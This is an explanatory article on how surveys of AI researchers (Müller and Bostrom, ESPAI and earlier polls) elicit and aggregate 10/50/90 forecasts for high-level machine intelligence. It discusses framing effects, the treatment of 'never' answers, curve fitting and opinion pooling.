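# 10/50/90 dates: how surveys ask AI experts when high-level machine intelligence will arrive

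## What the three dates are and how Müller and Bostrom asked for them

Surveys of artificial intelligence researchers often ask when machines will be able to do the work that people do. Many ask for three dates: the years by which a respondent sees a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such machines exist. Researchers often call the event high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though their definitions differ. Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the resulting dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075.

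Suppose one person had given those three answers. That person sees a 10% chance that HLMI exists by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The year 2022 has since passed, but that alone doesn't contradict anyone who gave it 10%. The percentages are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief. They can't be frequencies, because HLMI arrives at most once. A bet can make such a number concrete. Someone who believes 10% by 2022 should be indifferent between a prize that pays out if HLMI exists by then and the same prize for drawing the one red ball out of ten.

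The three answers are points on the person's cumulative curve, which is the graph of F(t), the probability they give to HLMI existing by year t. F can only stay level or rise over time. In this example, F(2022) = 0.10, F(2040) = 0.50 and F(2075) = 0.90. Subtracting one value from the next gives the probability that HLMI arrives between those dates, so this person puts 40% on the 18 years from 2022 to 2040 and another 40% on the 35 years from 2040 to 2075. The last 10% covers everything after 2075, including the possibility that HLMI never comes.

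Asking for three dates shows how uncertain a respondent is, which a single "expected year" would not. Suppose one person answers 2035, 2040 and 2045, and another answers 2030, 2040 and 2200. Both would probably say "2040" if asked for one year. But the first is fairly confident that HLMI will arrive within five years of 2040, while the second thinks it might come a little earlier than 2040 or a great deal later. "Expected year" is also ambiguous. It could mean the single likeliest year, the year with even odds, or the statistical mean, which doesn't exist for a person who gives any probability to "never".

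### The question, step by step

Müller and Bostrom began their online form by defining HLMI as a machine intelligence able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a test of behavior. They avoided "human-level intelligence" because the phrase puts some researchers off, and "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because those terms would have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most" was also ambiguous, since it could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. Their bar is lower than the one in the later Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asks about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

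Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had respondents tick the research approaches likely to contribute most to HLMI from a list of 17 options, partly to make them think about what HLMI would involve. About 18% of respondents, some 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only two people ticked "never" for the 10% date. So nearly all of those 30 declined to rule out a 10% chance of HLMI, even though they had just said that no method would contribute to it. Perhaps they read the item differently than intended, or perhaps they were clicking quickly. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat every tick on a form like this as a considered belief.

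Müller and Bostrom then told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and asked, "By what year would you see a" 10%, 50% or 90% "probability for such HLMI to exist?" All three answers are therefore conditional on that assumption. Respondents who took seriously the chance of a world war or a collapse of research funding would have given later dates without it.

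For each of the three probabilities, respondents could pick any year between 2012 and 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

### Who answered

The four groups differed a good deal in outlook. The PT-AI group attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. They were mostly theorists and often critical of claims that progress will be easy. The AGI group attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012 and were committed to that goal. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 listed the hundred most cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and often based in the United States.

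| Group | Answered / invited | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Each year is the median of a group's answers, which is the middle one when they are ordered from earliest to latest. Müller had organized the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organized or hosted the Oxford ones, so those two groups knew who was asking and responded at higher rates. A few people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent them the form once but counted the answer in each group, so the total of 170 may include some people twice.

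The bottom row depends heavily on who responded. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) point out in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that over 40% of the responses came from the AGI group, which had the shortest timelines. The overall 50% date of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups have dates of 2048 or 2050. Weighting the groups equally by averaging their four medians would give 2047. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives a range for the even-odds date, "around 2040-2050".

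Non-response is a harder problem. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If many skeptics felt the same way, the published dates are too early. To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from PT-AI and TOP100 and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later than that group's median. Three answers are very little evidence, and the 25 who still didn't respond may well be the people whose answers would change the dates.

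The paper is a safer source for the table than AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts. The summary gives the TOP100 dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all respondents together. This may be an error, and it puts the most eminent group's 50% date ten years earlier than the paper does.

### Medians, means and "never"

Müller and Bostrom also published means, which were much later than the medians. Across all respondents, the mean 50% date was 2081, against a median of 2040. The mean 90% date was 2183, against a median of 2075.

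The median shows where most respondents stand better than the mean does. Respondents could pick a year centuries away but none before 2012, so outliers could only pull the mean later. If one of 163 respondents switched from 2040 to 5000, the latest year on offer, the mean would move about 18 years later and the median would barely change. The standard deviation was 153 years for the 50% answers and 396 years for the 90% answers, so a few very distant dates clearly had a large effect on the means. The median does, however, hide the fact that some respondents gave dates centuries away.

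Two respondents ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28 (16.5% of the total) for the 90% date. A respondent can consistently name a year for 50% and tick "never" for 90% if they expect the cumulative probability of HLMI to pass 50% but level off below 90%. In *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom had interpreted such answers to an earlier poll the same way.

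Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. A mean can't include them, but a median can, by counting "never" as later than any year. Leaving them out barely changes the 10% and 50% dates, but it does affect the 90% date. Assuming that everyone else gave a year, the published 2075 is the median of 142 answers. If the 28 "never" answers are added at the late end, the median of all 170 falls about 60% of the way through the 142 dated answers instead of halfway. That median can't be earlier than 2075 and is probably later, though we can't tell by how much from the published tables. So the published 90% date describes only the people who think that 90% will be reached, and Müller and Bostrom's conclusion that experts find HLMI "very likely" by 2075 is a bit stronger than the answers support.

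Later surveys have also left out "never" answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed conference attendees in 2018 and let them enter any number of years. They treated anything above 5,000 as "never" and dropped those answers from the numerical analysis. Surveyors can easily avoid the problem by counting "never" as the latest possible answer when taking the median and printing the number of "never" answers beside each date.

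### Three medians are not one forecast

So far 2022, 2040 and 2075 have stood in for one person's beliefs. But Müller and Bostrom took the median of each column separately, and the middle person in one column need not be the middle person in the next. Here are three invented respondents:

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2022 | 2030 | 2045 | 23 |
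| Ben | 2018 | 2040 | 2100 | 82 |
| Cleo | 2035 | 2060 | 2075 | 40 |
| Median of each column | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 40 |

The bottom row matches the published result, taking its 10% date from Ada, its 50% date from Ben and its 90% date from Cleo. None of the three holds that forecast. Ada would call 2075 far too late for a 90% date, and Cleo thinks it more likely than not that HLMI still won't exist in 2050.

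The 53-year span between the published dates is also an unreliable measure of the typical expert's uncertainty. In the example, the median respondent's own range is 40 years, and nobody's is 53. Measuring individual uncertainty requires computing each person's range first and then summarizing the ranges.

The medians also don't show how much the respondents disagree. Ada's and Cleo's 50% dates are 30 years apart, but they could be 300 years apart without changing the median. Müller and Bostrom plotted the disagreement in a graph with one rising line for each probability. The vertical axis is the proportion of experts, although the lines look like cumulative probability curves for HLMI. For example, the height of the 50% line at 2060 is the share of experts who give HLMI at least even odds by 2060, not the probability that HLMI exists by then.

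### Where the format came from

Earlier polls mostly took one answer per person. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organizers asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never", according to figures Müller and Bostrom obtained. A vote like this doesn't show how confident each person was.

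In March 2009, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (*How long until human-level AI?*, 2011) asked 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence for something close to the three dates. They adapted their form from studies in which climate scientists gave their judgments as probabilities. The form covered four milestones: passing a third-grade school exam, passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a human), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human ability. For each milestone, participants gave dates at 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confidence, plus a "best estimate". AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* treats the best estimate as a 50% date, which gives median 10/50/90 dates of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for the Turing test, but notes that one participant seems to have understood it as something else. Later surveys avoided this ambiguity by asking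 for a 50% date explicitly.

In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom used paper forms at a conference in Oxford to ask for the years by which there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", assuming no global catastrophe halts progress. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%, and the medians were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Respondents agreed much more closely on the 10% date, where the middle half of answers lay between 2020 and 2030, than on the 90% date, where it lay between 2100 and 2250. Müller and Bostrom deliberately kept their own question similar to make the answers comparable.

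Starting in 2011, the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed experts nearly the same question. He first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", and several of his correspondents objected to the phrase. In Kruel's *Q&A with Experts on Risks from AI 2*, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson replaced it with his own definition, machines that perform around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do, and answered 2030, 2050 and 2100. By the time of his *Interview Series on Risks from AI*, Kruel was asking about AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" in science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Others gave no dates. Hector Levesque, who works on knowledge representation, replied "No idea." According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel interviewed 37 people, and the medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 come from the 20 who gave a full set of numbers.

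## Asking for years or asking for probabilities

Müller and Bostrom named three probabilities and asked respondents for the years. A survey can instead name the years and ask for the probabilities. Both kinds of answer are points on the same cumulative curve. Someone who sees an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked about 50% and "50%" when asked about 20 years. The two questions should therefore produce the same forecast, but among AI researchers in 2023, the choice of question moved the date for a 50% chance of HLMI by about 20 years.

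That figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on the 2023 wave, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In ESPAI, HLMI must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents are told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

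### The two forms

Grace and colleagues randomly gave half the respondents fixed-probabilities questions, which give a probability and ask for a number of years, and half fixed-years questions, which give a number of years and ask for a probability. Each person kept the same form throughout the survey to minimize confusion. The wording has hardly changed between waves. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the fixed-probabilities version asks "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% "probability of HLMI existing?" The fixed-years version asks "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both begin with Müller and Bostrom's instruction to assume no major disruption to science.

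*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) includes the raw 2023 answers. Fixed-probabilities respondents gave median dates 5, 20 and 50 years away for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Fixed-years respondents gave median chances of 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years, so their 10% and 50% points were twice as far away. Respondents were assigned a form at random, and each group had more than 800 people, so the difference almost certainly comes from the question. Medians taken column by column can mislead, as Ada, Ben and Cleo showed, but the doubling also appears when Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. The 50% point was then 17 years away in one form and 34 in the other.

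The effect is also large compared with the disagreement among respondents. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salespeople. About 85% of the respondents asked for a year put the even-odds date at 2043 or earlier, but only about half of those asked for a probability for 2043 gave 50% or more.

ESPAI's authors found the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The 2016 medians, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), cover several single jobs as well as HLMI and "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation:

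| Event | Years to 10% / 50% / 90% | Chance in 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 / 10 / 20 | 50% / 75% / 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 / 13.5 / 20 | 30% / 60% / 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 / 30 / 50 | 5% / 20% / 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 / 50 / 100 | 0% / 1% / 10% |
| HLMI | 15 / 40 / 100 | 1% / 10% / 30% (at 40 years) |
| FAOL | 50 / 90 / 200 | 0% / 0.01% / 3% |

AI Impacts describes the fixed-years answers as later across the board, which is nearly right. For truck drivers, both groups gave 50% at 10 years and differed only after that. At 20 years, the fixed-years group gave 75% and the fixed-probabilities group gave 90%. On the questions about surgeons and AI researchers, the answers already differ in the middle of the curve. AI Impacts had also seen the effect in trials on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, so it isn't limited to AI researchers.

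For HLMI alone, the 2016 evidence was fairly weak. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, ran a regression that controlled for respondents' region, seniority, citations and gender. Their coefficient implies that respondents given fixed probabilities named dates about 29% nearer than those given fixed years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 49%. The 2023 wave had more than six times as many HLMI answers and found a bigger difference.

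### What experiments on judgment can explain

Psychologists and decision analysts have compared the two ways of asking on quantities whose true values they could look up. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) reports one such experiment. In one procedure, the experimenters fixed a probability, shown as the colored sector of a disc called a probability wheel, and participants arrived at the matching value by comparing the quantity with the wheel. In the other, the experimenters fixed the value and participants arrived at its probability. Fixing the value worked slightly but consistently better. Participants contradicted themselves less often (by giving a lower cumulative probability to a higher value), and their estimates were more accurate and more precise. They also worked a little faster, and most of them preferred this procedure.

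Other studies found larger effects in the same direction. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran had the same people use three methods: a 90% confidence interval, separate estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles, and a method called SPIES, in which they spread 100% over a set of ranges covering every possible value. The intervals Haran derived from the SPIES answers contained the truth significantly more often than those from either of the other methods. Fixed-years questions loosely resemble SPIES, since the survey supplies the ranges and the respondent supplies the probabilities. But SPIES users must give a number to every range, whereas ESPAI respondents never have to write down the probability they are leaving for "after 40 years, or never".

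The usual explanation for such results is overprecision, which means that people give ranges that are too narrow for what they know. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required, and that the format made a large difference. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time contained it 39% of the time when people gave a single range they were 80% sure of, and 57% of the time when they gave a low value and a high value separately, each with 90% confidence. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman suggested that thinking about each bound separately brings more evidence to mind. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form already asks for the 10% and 90% dates separately, so it avoids the worst of these formats.

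Expertise might not help much. For *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego for 90% intervals about both the IT industry and the university. On the subject they knew better, people centered their ranges closer to the truth but also made them narrower. The two effects canceled out, so experts missed about as often as novices. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) found in three experiments that people were aware of their ignorance but didn't know how far to spread their probabilities to allow for it.

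Overprecision explains only some of ESPAI's framing effect. If the fixed-probabilities form only made people's curves too narrow, switching to fixed years would stretch the curve in both directions, making the 10% date earlier and the 90% date later. The truck-driver answers fit that pattern, since the midpoint stays put and the later part of the curve flattens. But narrowness can't explain the 2023 HLMI answers, where the whole curve shifted later, with the 10% date moving from 5 years to 10 and the 50% date also moving later.

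Several other explanations are possible, though none has direct evidence behind it:

- In the questions about occupations, the fixed-probabilities form glosses 10% as a "small chance". A respondent for whom a small chance means 1% or 2% would then name too early a year. But the HLMI question has no such words, and the effect appears there too.
- Asking for the year in which HLMI reaches 90% seems to presuppose that it will get there. ESPAI has no box for "never", although respondents can type the word, and the analysts coded it as 100 million years in 2023. The mean 90% date for HLMI was about 457,000 years, which works out to only about four such answers among some 875 people. A far larger share of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked the box they were given. The surveys differ in other ways, but some of ESPAI's doubters may have typed a distant year to be cooperative. This would mostly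 distort the 90% dates.
- Some fixed-years respondents may have read the three boxes as separate periods. A person who meant 10% for the first decade, 30% for the second and 60% for the next 20 years would type 10, 30 and 60, and the analysts would take this to mean 60% by year 40 instead of 100%. Grace and colleagues removed answers in which the probability fell over time, from about 200 people, and removed some further answers adding up to 100% from people who had made that mistake elsewhere. Someone whose numbers always rose would have slipped through. Still, the first box means the same thing on either reading, and the two groups already differ there.

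That leaves no good explanation for the shift in the early and middle parts of the HLMI curve, and it doesn't settle which form of the question to trust. In their 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote that "we do not know if one framing is more accurate than the other", and gave the two equal weight. The laboratory results favor fixed years, but they concern facts that someone could look up. Nobody has shown that the advantage carries over to dates decades away.

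### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI contains a second, larger framing effect. Some respondents got a block of questions about occupations instead of the HLMI question. The last question in the block asks about FAOL, which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the published 2023 aggregates, which average fitted curves from both question forms (years and probabilities), the probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047 and that of FAOL in 2116.

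These dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it would seem that they can do every job made up of those tasks. FAOL should then come no later than HLMI, or at most a little later if there is more to a job than its tasks. The raw medians from Adamczewski have the same problem:

| Event (2023) | Years to 10% / 50% / 90% | Chance in 10 years | 20 years | 40 or 50 years |
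|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 / 20 / 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (at 40) |
| FAOL | 40 / 70 / 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (at 50) |

Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, so no one contradicted themselves. But ESPAI assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same beliefs.

Besides using different definitions, the blocks give different instructions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume no disruption, so FAOL respondents could allow for setbacks to science. As a rough calculation, suppose HLMI and FAOL were the same event and both groups held the same views. The chance of FAOL within 20 years would then be at least 30% multiplied by the chance that no disruption occurs. For disruption alone to explain the 2% answer, respondents would have to put the chance of 20 undisrupted years below 7%. Some AI researchers may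 be that pessimistic, but it's very unlikely that the typical one is.

The order of the questions is a better candidate. FAOL respondents first date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name and date an occupation that they expect to be among the last to go, before finally dating FAOL itself. In 2016 the median dates for the "last" occupation were 50, 100 and 200 years away, and those for FAOL were 50, 90 and 200, so respondents may have largely carried one answer over to the next. Thinking of the hardest job is a sensible way to date the automation of all jobs, so this isn't obviously a bias. HLMI respondents might have given later dates if they had done the same.

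Even so, the sequence can't fully explain the later dates. The AI researcher question comes in the first group of four jobs, before anyone has to think of a final occupation. In 2016 its median even-odds date was 50 years away, against 40 for HLMI, although AI research is surely one of the tasks that HLMI covers. Picturing a particular job seems to lead people to give later dates. From their experience of testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest in the preprint that people may associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may estimate when the machines will be adopted despite the instruction not to. Both suggestions are guesses. The definition, the condition and the preceding questions all differ between the blocks, so the data can't separate their effects.

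Readers rarely hear about the later date, for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a figure for either HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI figure, and one gave both.

### Choices for a survey designer

If a survey can use only one form, the choice depends on its purpose. Fixed-probabilities questions allow comparison with Müller and Bostrom and most of the earlier polls. If comparison doesn't matter, the laboratory evidence slightly favors fixed-years questions. Whichever form the survey uses, the report should print the question beside the result and warn that the other form might have moved the 50% date by a factor of two.

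With a few hundred respondents or more, it is better to randomize which form each person gets, as ESPAI does, and to publish each form's results separately before combining them. Averaging the two is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which is more accurate, but if one form is right and the other is off by 20 years, the average is also wrong. Randomizing could also settle some of the questions about HLMI and FAOL. A survey could independently vary the definition, the no-disruption condition and whether the single occupations come first, which makes eight combinations. The 2,488 people who answered one question or the other in 2023 would have given each combination about 310 respondents, more than the 259 who answered the HLMI question in 2016.

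Fixed-years questions need years that cover the probabilities of interest. ESPAI's last year for FAOL is 50 years out, where the median answer is 10%, so any 50% date from that form is an extrapolation. Also asking about 100 years out would help. The years should also be the same for every event. ESPAI's HLMI question stops at 40 years and its other questions at 50 because of a mistake in the 2016 survey. The team kept the difference so that the waves would stay comparable. Surveys could also use calendar years, since "in 20 years" meant 2036 in the first wave and 2043 in 2023, so the raw answers from different waves refer to different dates.

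Finally, a survey could show respondents what their answers imply. In ESPAI they typed numbers into text fields and, as Adamczewski points out, never saw the curves that the analysts later fitted. If the survey drew the full curve, respondents might simply accept its shape between the three points, which comes from the software. A safer check is to restate the answers in words: "You have given a 40% chance that this happens more than 40 years from now, or never. Is that right?" This would reveal anyone who had read the boxes as separate periods, and would give doubters an explicit place for "never". It might also bring the two forms closer together, which a designer could test by showing it to a random half of each group and recording the answers before and after.

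## Turning three answers into a curve, and many curves into one

Müller and Bostrom could take medians straight from the answers because everyone had answered the same question. ESPAI has two question forms to combine, and an answer of "20 years" can't be averaged with an answer of "30%". Once each person has a full cumulative curve, an analyst can read off everyone's probability for any year and combine those. Curves also let analysts compare waves at the same calendar year and combine the HLMI and FAOL questions, whose last fixed years differ.

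Three answers don't determine a curve, so everything between and beyond the three points comes from the analyst. For a single question in a single form, it may therefore be better to report the raw answers, as Adamczewski points out in his reanalysis of the 2023 data, which AI Impacts (2024) published.

### Fitting one person's curve

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, and the later waves kept the method. A gamma distribution has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability density at t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), and the cumulative curve F(t) is the area under that density up to t. Doubling θ doubles the number of years until each date. The shape controls the dates' relative spacing. With a shape of 1, the 90% date is about 22 times as far away as the 10% date, compared with only 2.3 times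 for a shape of 10.

Every gamma curve starts at zero today, which suits an event that hasn't happened yet. It also approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent the belief that HLMI may never come.

To choose k and θ, the analysts compare the curve with the respondent's answers. Suppose the curve gives probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ at the years a respondent named for 10%, 50% and 90%. The rule is to pick the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

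(q₁ − 0.10)² + (q₂ − 0.50)² + (q₃ − 0.90)²

The same rule works for fixed-years answers, with the respondent's own probabilities in place of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. Either way, it measures errors in probability, not years.

In 2023, the median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. For someone who gave those three answers, a gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 years gives 10.2% at 5 years, 50.0% at 20 and 88.4% at 50, for a total squared error of about 0.00025. The least-squares fit has a shape of about 1.59 and a scale of about 15.5 years, and gives 9.6%, 50.7% and 89.6%, for a total squared error of about 0.00007. The examples below use the first curve because it is close enough and has a rounder shape parameter. Its own 10/50/90 points are 4.9, 20 and 53 years.

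### When the curve misses an answer

A respondent who answers 5, 20 and 200 years is harder to fit. The curve has only two parameters, so the first two answers determine it, and it passes 99.99% well before year 200. A curve that reached 90% in year 200 would miss the 10% answer badly.

Least squares resolves this conflict by more or less ignoring the 90% answer. Moving a 90% answer to 100% adds only 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, the same as moving a 50% answer to 60%. In the real fits, Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve couldn't match all three points, it tended to fit two well and miss the third, which in the worst fits was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, reducing the chance that it would take longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. By Adamczewski's informal count, more than 15% of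 the fits were extremely poor, though the typical one was acceptable.

His first remedy is to replace squared error with log loss. For an answer p and a fitted probability q, the log loss is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

and the analyst adds this up over the three answers. When p is 0.9, the second term grows without limit as q approaches 1, so the fit can't treat near-certainty as a small error. Moving 90% to 99.98% now costs about 26 times as much as moving 50% to 60%, although the squared errors are almost equal.

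However, log loss would work badly for answers of "never", which ESPAI's analysts recorded as 100 million years. If a respondent typed 10 years, 50 years and "never", minimizing log loss would require leaving some probability beyond year 100 million, and the gamma curve could do that only by going nearly flat and missing the other two answers. With squared error, the fitted curve misses the "never" instead. This is probably partly why Grace and colleagues found that the exact number they substituted for "never" made no difference to their results.

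Adamczewski's second remedy is to replace the gamma distribution with what he calls flexible distributions, which are smooth curves that pass through all three points. They come from his proprietary software, but he has published the fitted curves and his code. Matching the answers exactly is a clear improvement, since ESPAI never gave a reason for imposing a gamma shape that respondents hadn't specified. But the shape of the curve between the points still depends on the software.

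Neither remedy matters much for the published result. Adamczewski tried log loss, flexible distributions and two other standard families, the Weibull and the generalized gamma, and the combined curve hardly changed. He says he doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that the good fits outnumber the bad ones. That is plausible, because if 15% of respondents' curves were 10 percentage points too high in some year, the average for that year would be only 1.5 points too high. So the fit matters less than the method of combining the curves, unless a surveyor wants to describe individual respondents.

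### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

ESPAI combines individual curves by averaging probabilities. For each year, it takes the mean of all respondents' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. The result is the curve you would get by picking a respondent at random and then drawing a date from that person's beliefs. Statisticians call it a mixture, or a linear opinion pool.

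Alternatively, the analyst can take each probability and compute the mean of the years at which respondents reach it. The two procedures can give quite different dates. Suppose the respondent above, with shape 1.5 and a 50% date 20 years away, is called Dora, and a second respondent, Emil, has a curve of the same shape with a 50% date 100 years away.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
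|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 5 | 20 | 53 |
| Emil | 25 | 100 | 264 |
| Averaging their probabilities | 8 | 40 | 196 |
| Averaging their years | 15 | 60 | 159 |

Averaging probabilities gives a 50% date of 40 years, when Dora is at 81% and Emil at 19%. This is much closer to Dora's 50% date than to Emil's. The early part of the averaged curve comes almost entirely from Dora, who is at about 18% at 8 years, while Emil is at 2%. The late part depends on Emil, because Dora is practically certain long before the average reaches 90%. That happens only when Emil reaches 80%, in year 196.

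The same thing happens in the real data. The 2023 HLMI curves for the two question forms reached 50% after 17 and 34 years. Grace and colleagues combined them into a curve that reached 50% after 24 years, a little sooner than the midpoint of 25.5.

In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl and colleagues proved that the two averages always have the same mean, but that averaging the forecast quantity (here, years) always gives the narrower distribution. Dora and Emil's combined mean is 76 years either way, but the standard deviation is about 90 years if we average probabilities and 62 if we average years. Taylor and Meng call this extra spread a significant drawback of averaging probabilities, which is still the most common method.

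Whether narrower is better depends on the experts. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both methods on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, and averaging the quantities did better. But *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared methods across 49 studies of expert judgment and found a problem with it. Averaging the quantities gave the most informative forecasts, but they failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, when an accurate method would fail in two or three. If AI researchers give ranges that are too narrow, as people usually do in laboratory tests, some extra width in the combined curve would help.

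Averaging years doesn't work for ESPAI, because a single "never" adds about 114,000 years to the mean of 875 answers. Müller and Bostrom's mean 50% date, which is four decades later than their median, has a milder form of the same problem. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of any one answer, since one person among 875 can change the combined probability for any year by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

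### The median and the geometric mean of odds

An analyst can also take the median of everyone's probabilities at each year. Taking the median of their years at each probability gives the same curve. Suppose an odd number of people have steadily rising curves. If most of them are above 50% by 2060, then most of them have 50% dates before 2060, so the two medians have to agree. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* had already shown that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

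That paper also found that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. This is a weak reason to prefer the median here, because AI researchers aren't independent (they read the same papers and follow the same news) and nobody knows whether their curves are calibrated decades ahead.

In every ESPAI question that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve started below the mean and later overtook it. The FAOL answers show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities, but a minority give high ones and pull up the mean. For 2500, most people are nearly certain that FAOL will have arrived, and a minority of doubters hold the mean down. Neither minority moves the median much, so the median gives a more confident forecast. The median can also jump when only a few people change their minds. For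 2080 and 2100, the FAOL answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. If 51% of respondents were at 0% and 49% at 100%, a few people switching to 100% could move the median from 0% to 100%, while the mean would rise only from 49% to just over 50%.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert back. Adamczewski illustrates it with two experts who say 1% and 10%. The ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the expert who says 0.1% has good evidence, and a disadvantage if that expert is just overconfident.

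*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the ordinary mean. If one expert is right and you can't tell which, the mean is the probability you should hold. The mean is also the only one of these methods whose results reliably add up to 100%. In the essay's example, three experts assess three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The mean gives each outcome 33.3%, for a total of 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, and the median gives each 25%, for a total of 75%.

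For this reason, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, uses both medians and means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) normally reports medians, but uses means for two questions in which respondents divide 100% among several scenarios. The problem is less serious for cumulative curves, because all three methods produce a curve that never falls. But with the median or the geometric mean of odds, the probability for "between 2040 and 2060" can differ depending on whether it is calculated by combining people's probabilities for that period directly or by subtracting the combined curve's value at 2040 from its value at 2060.

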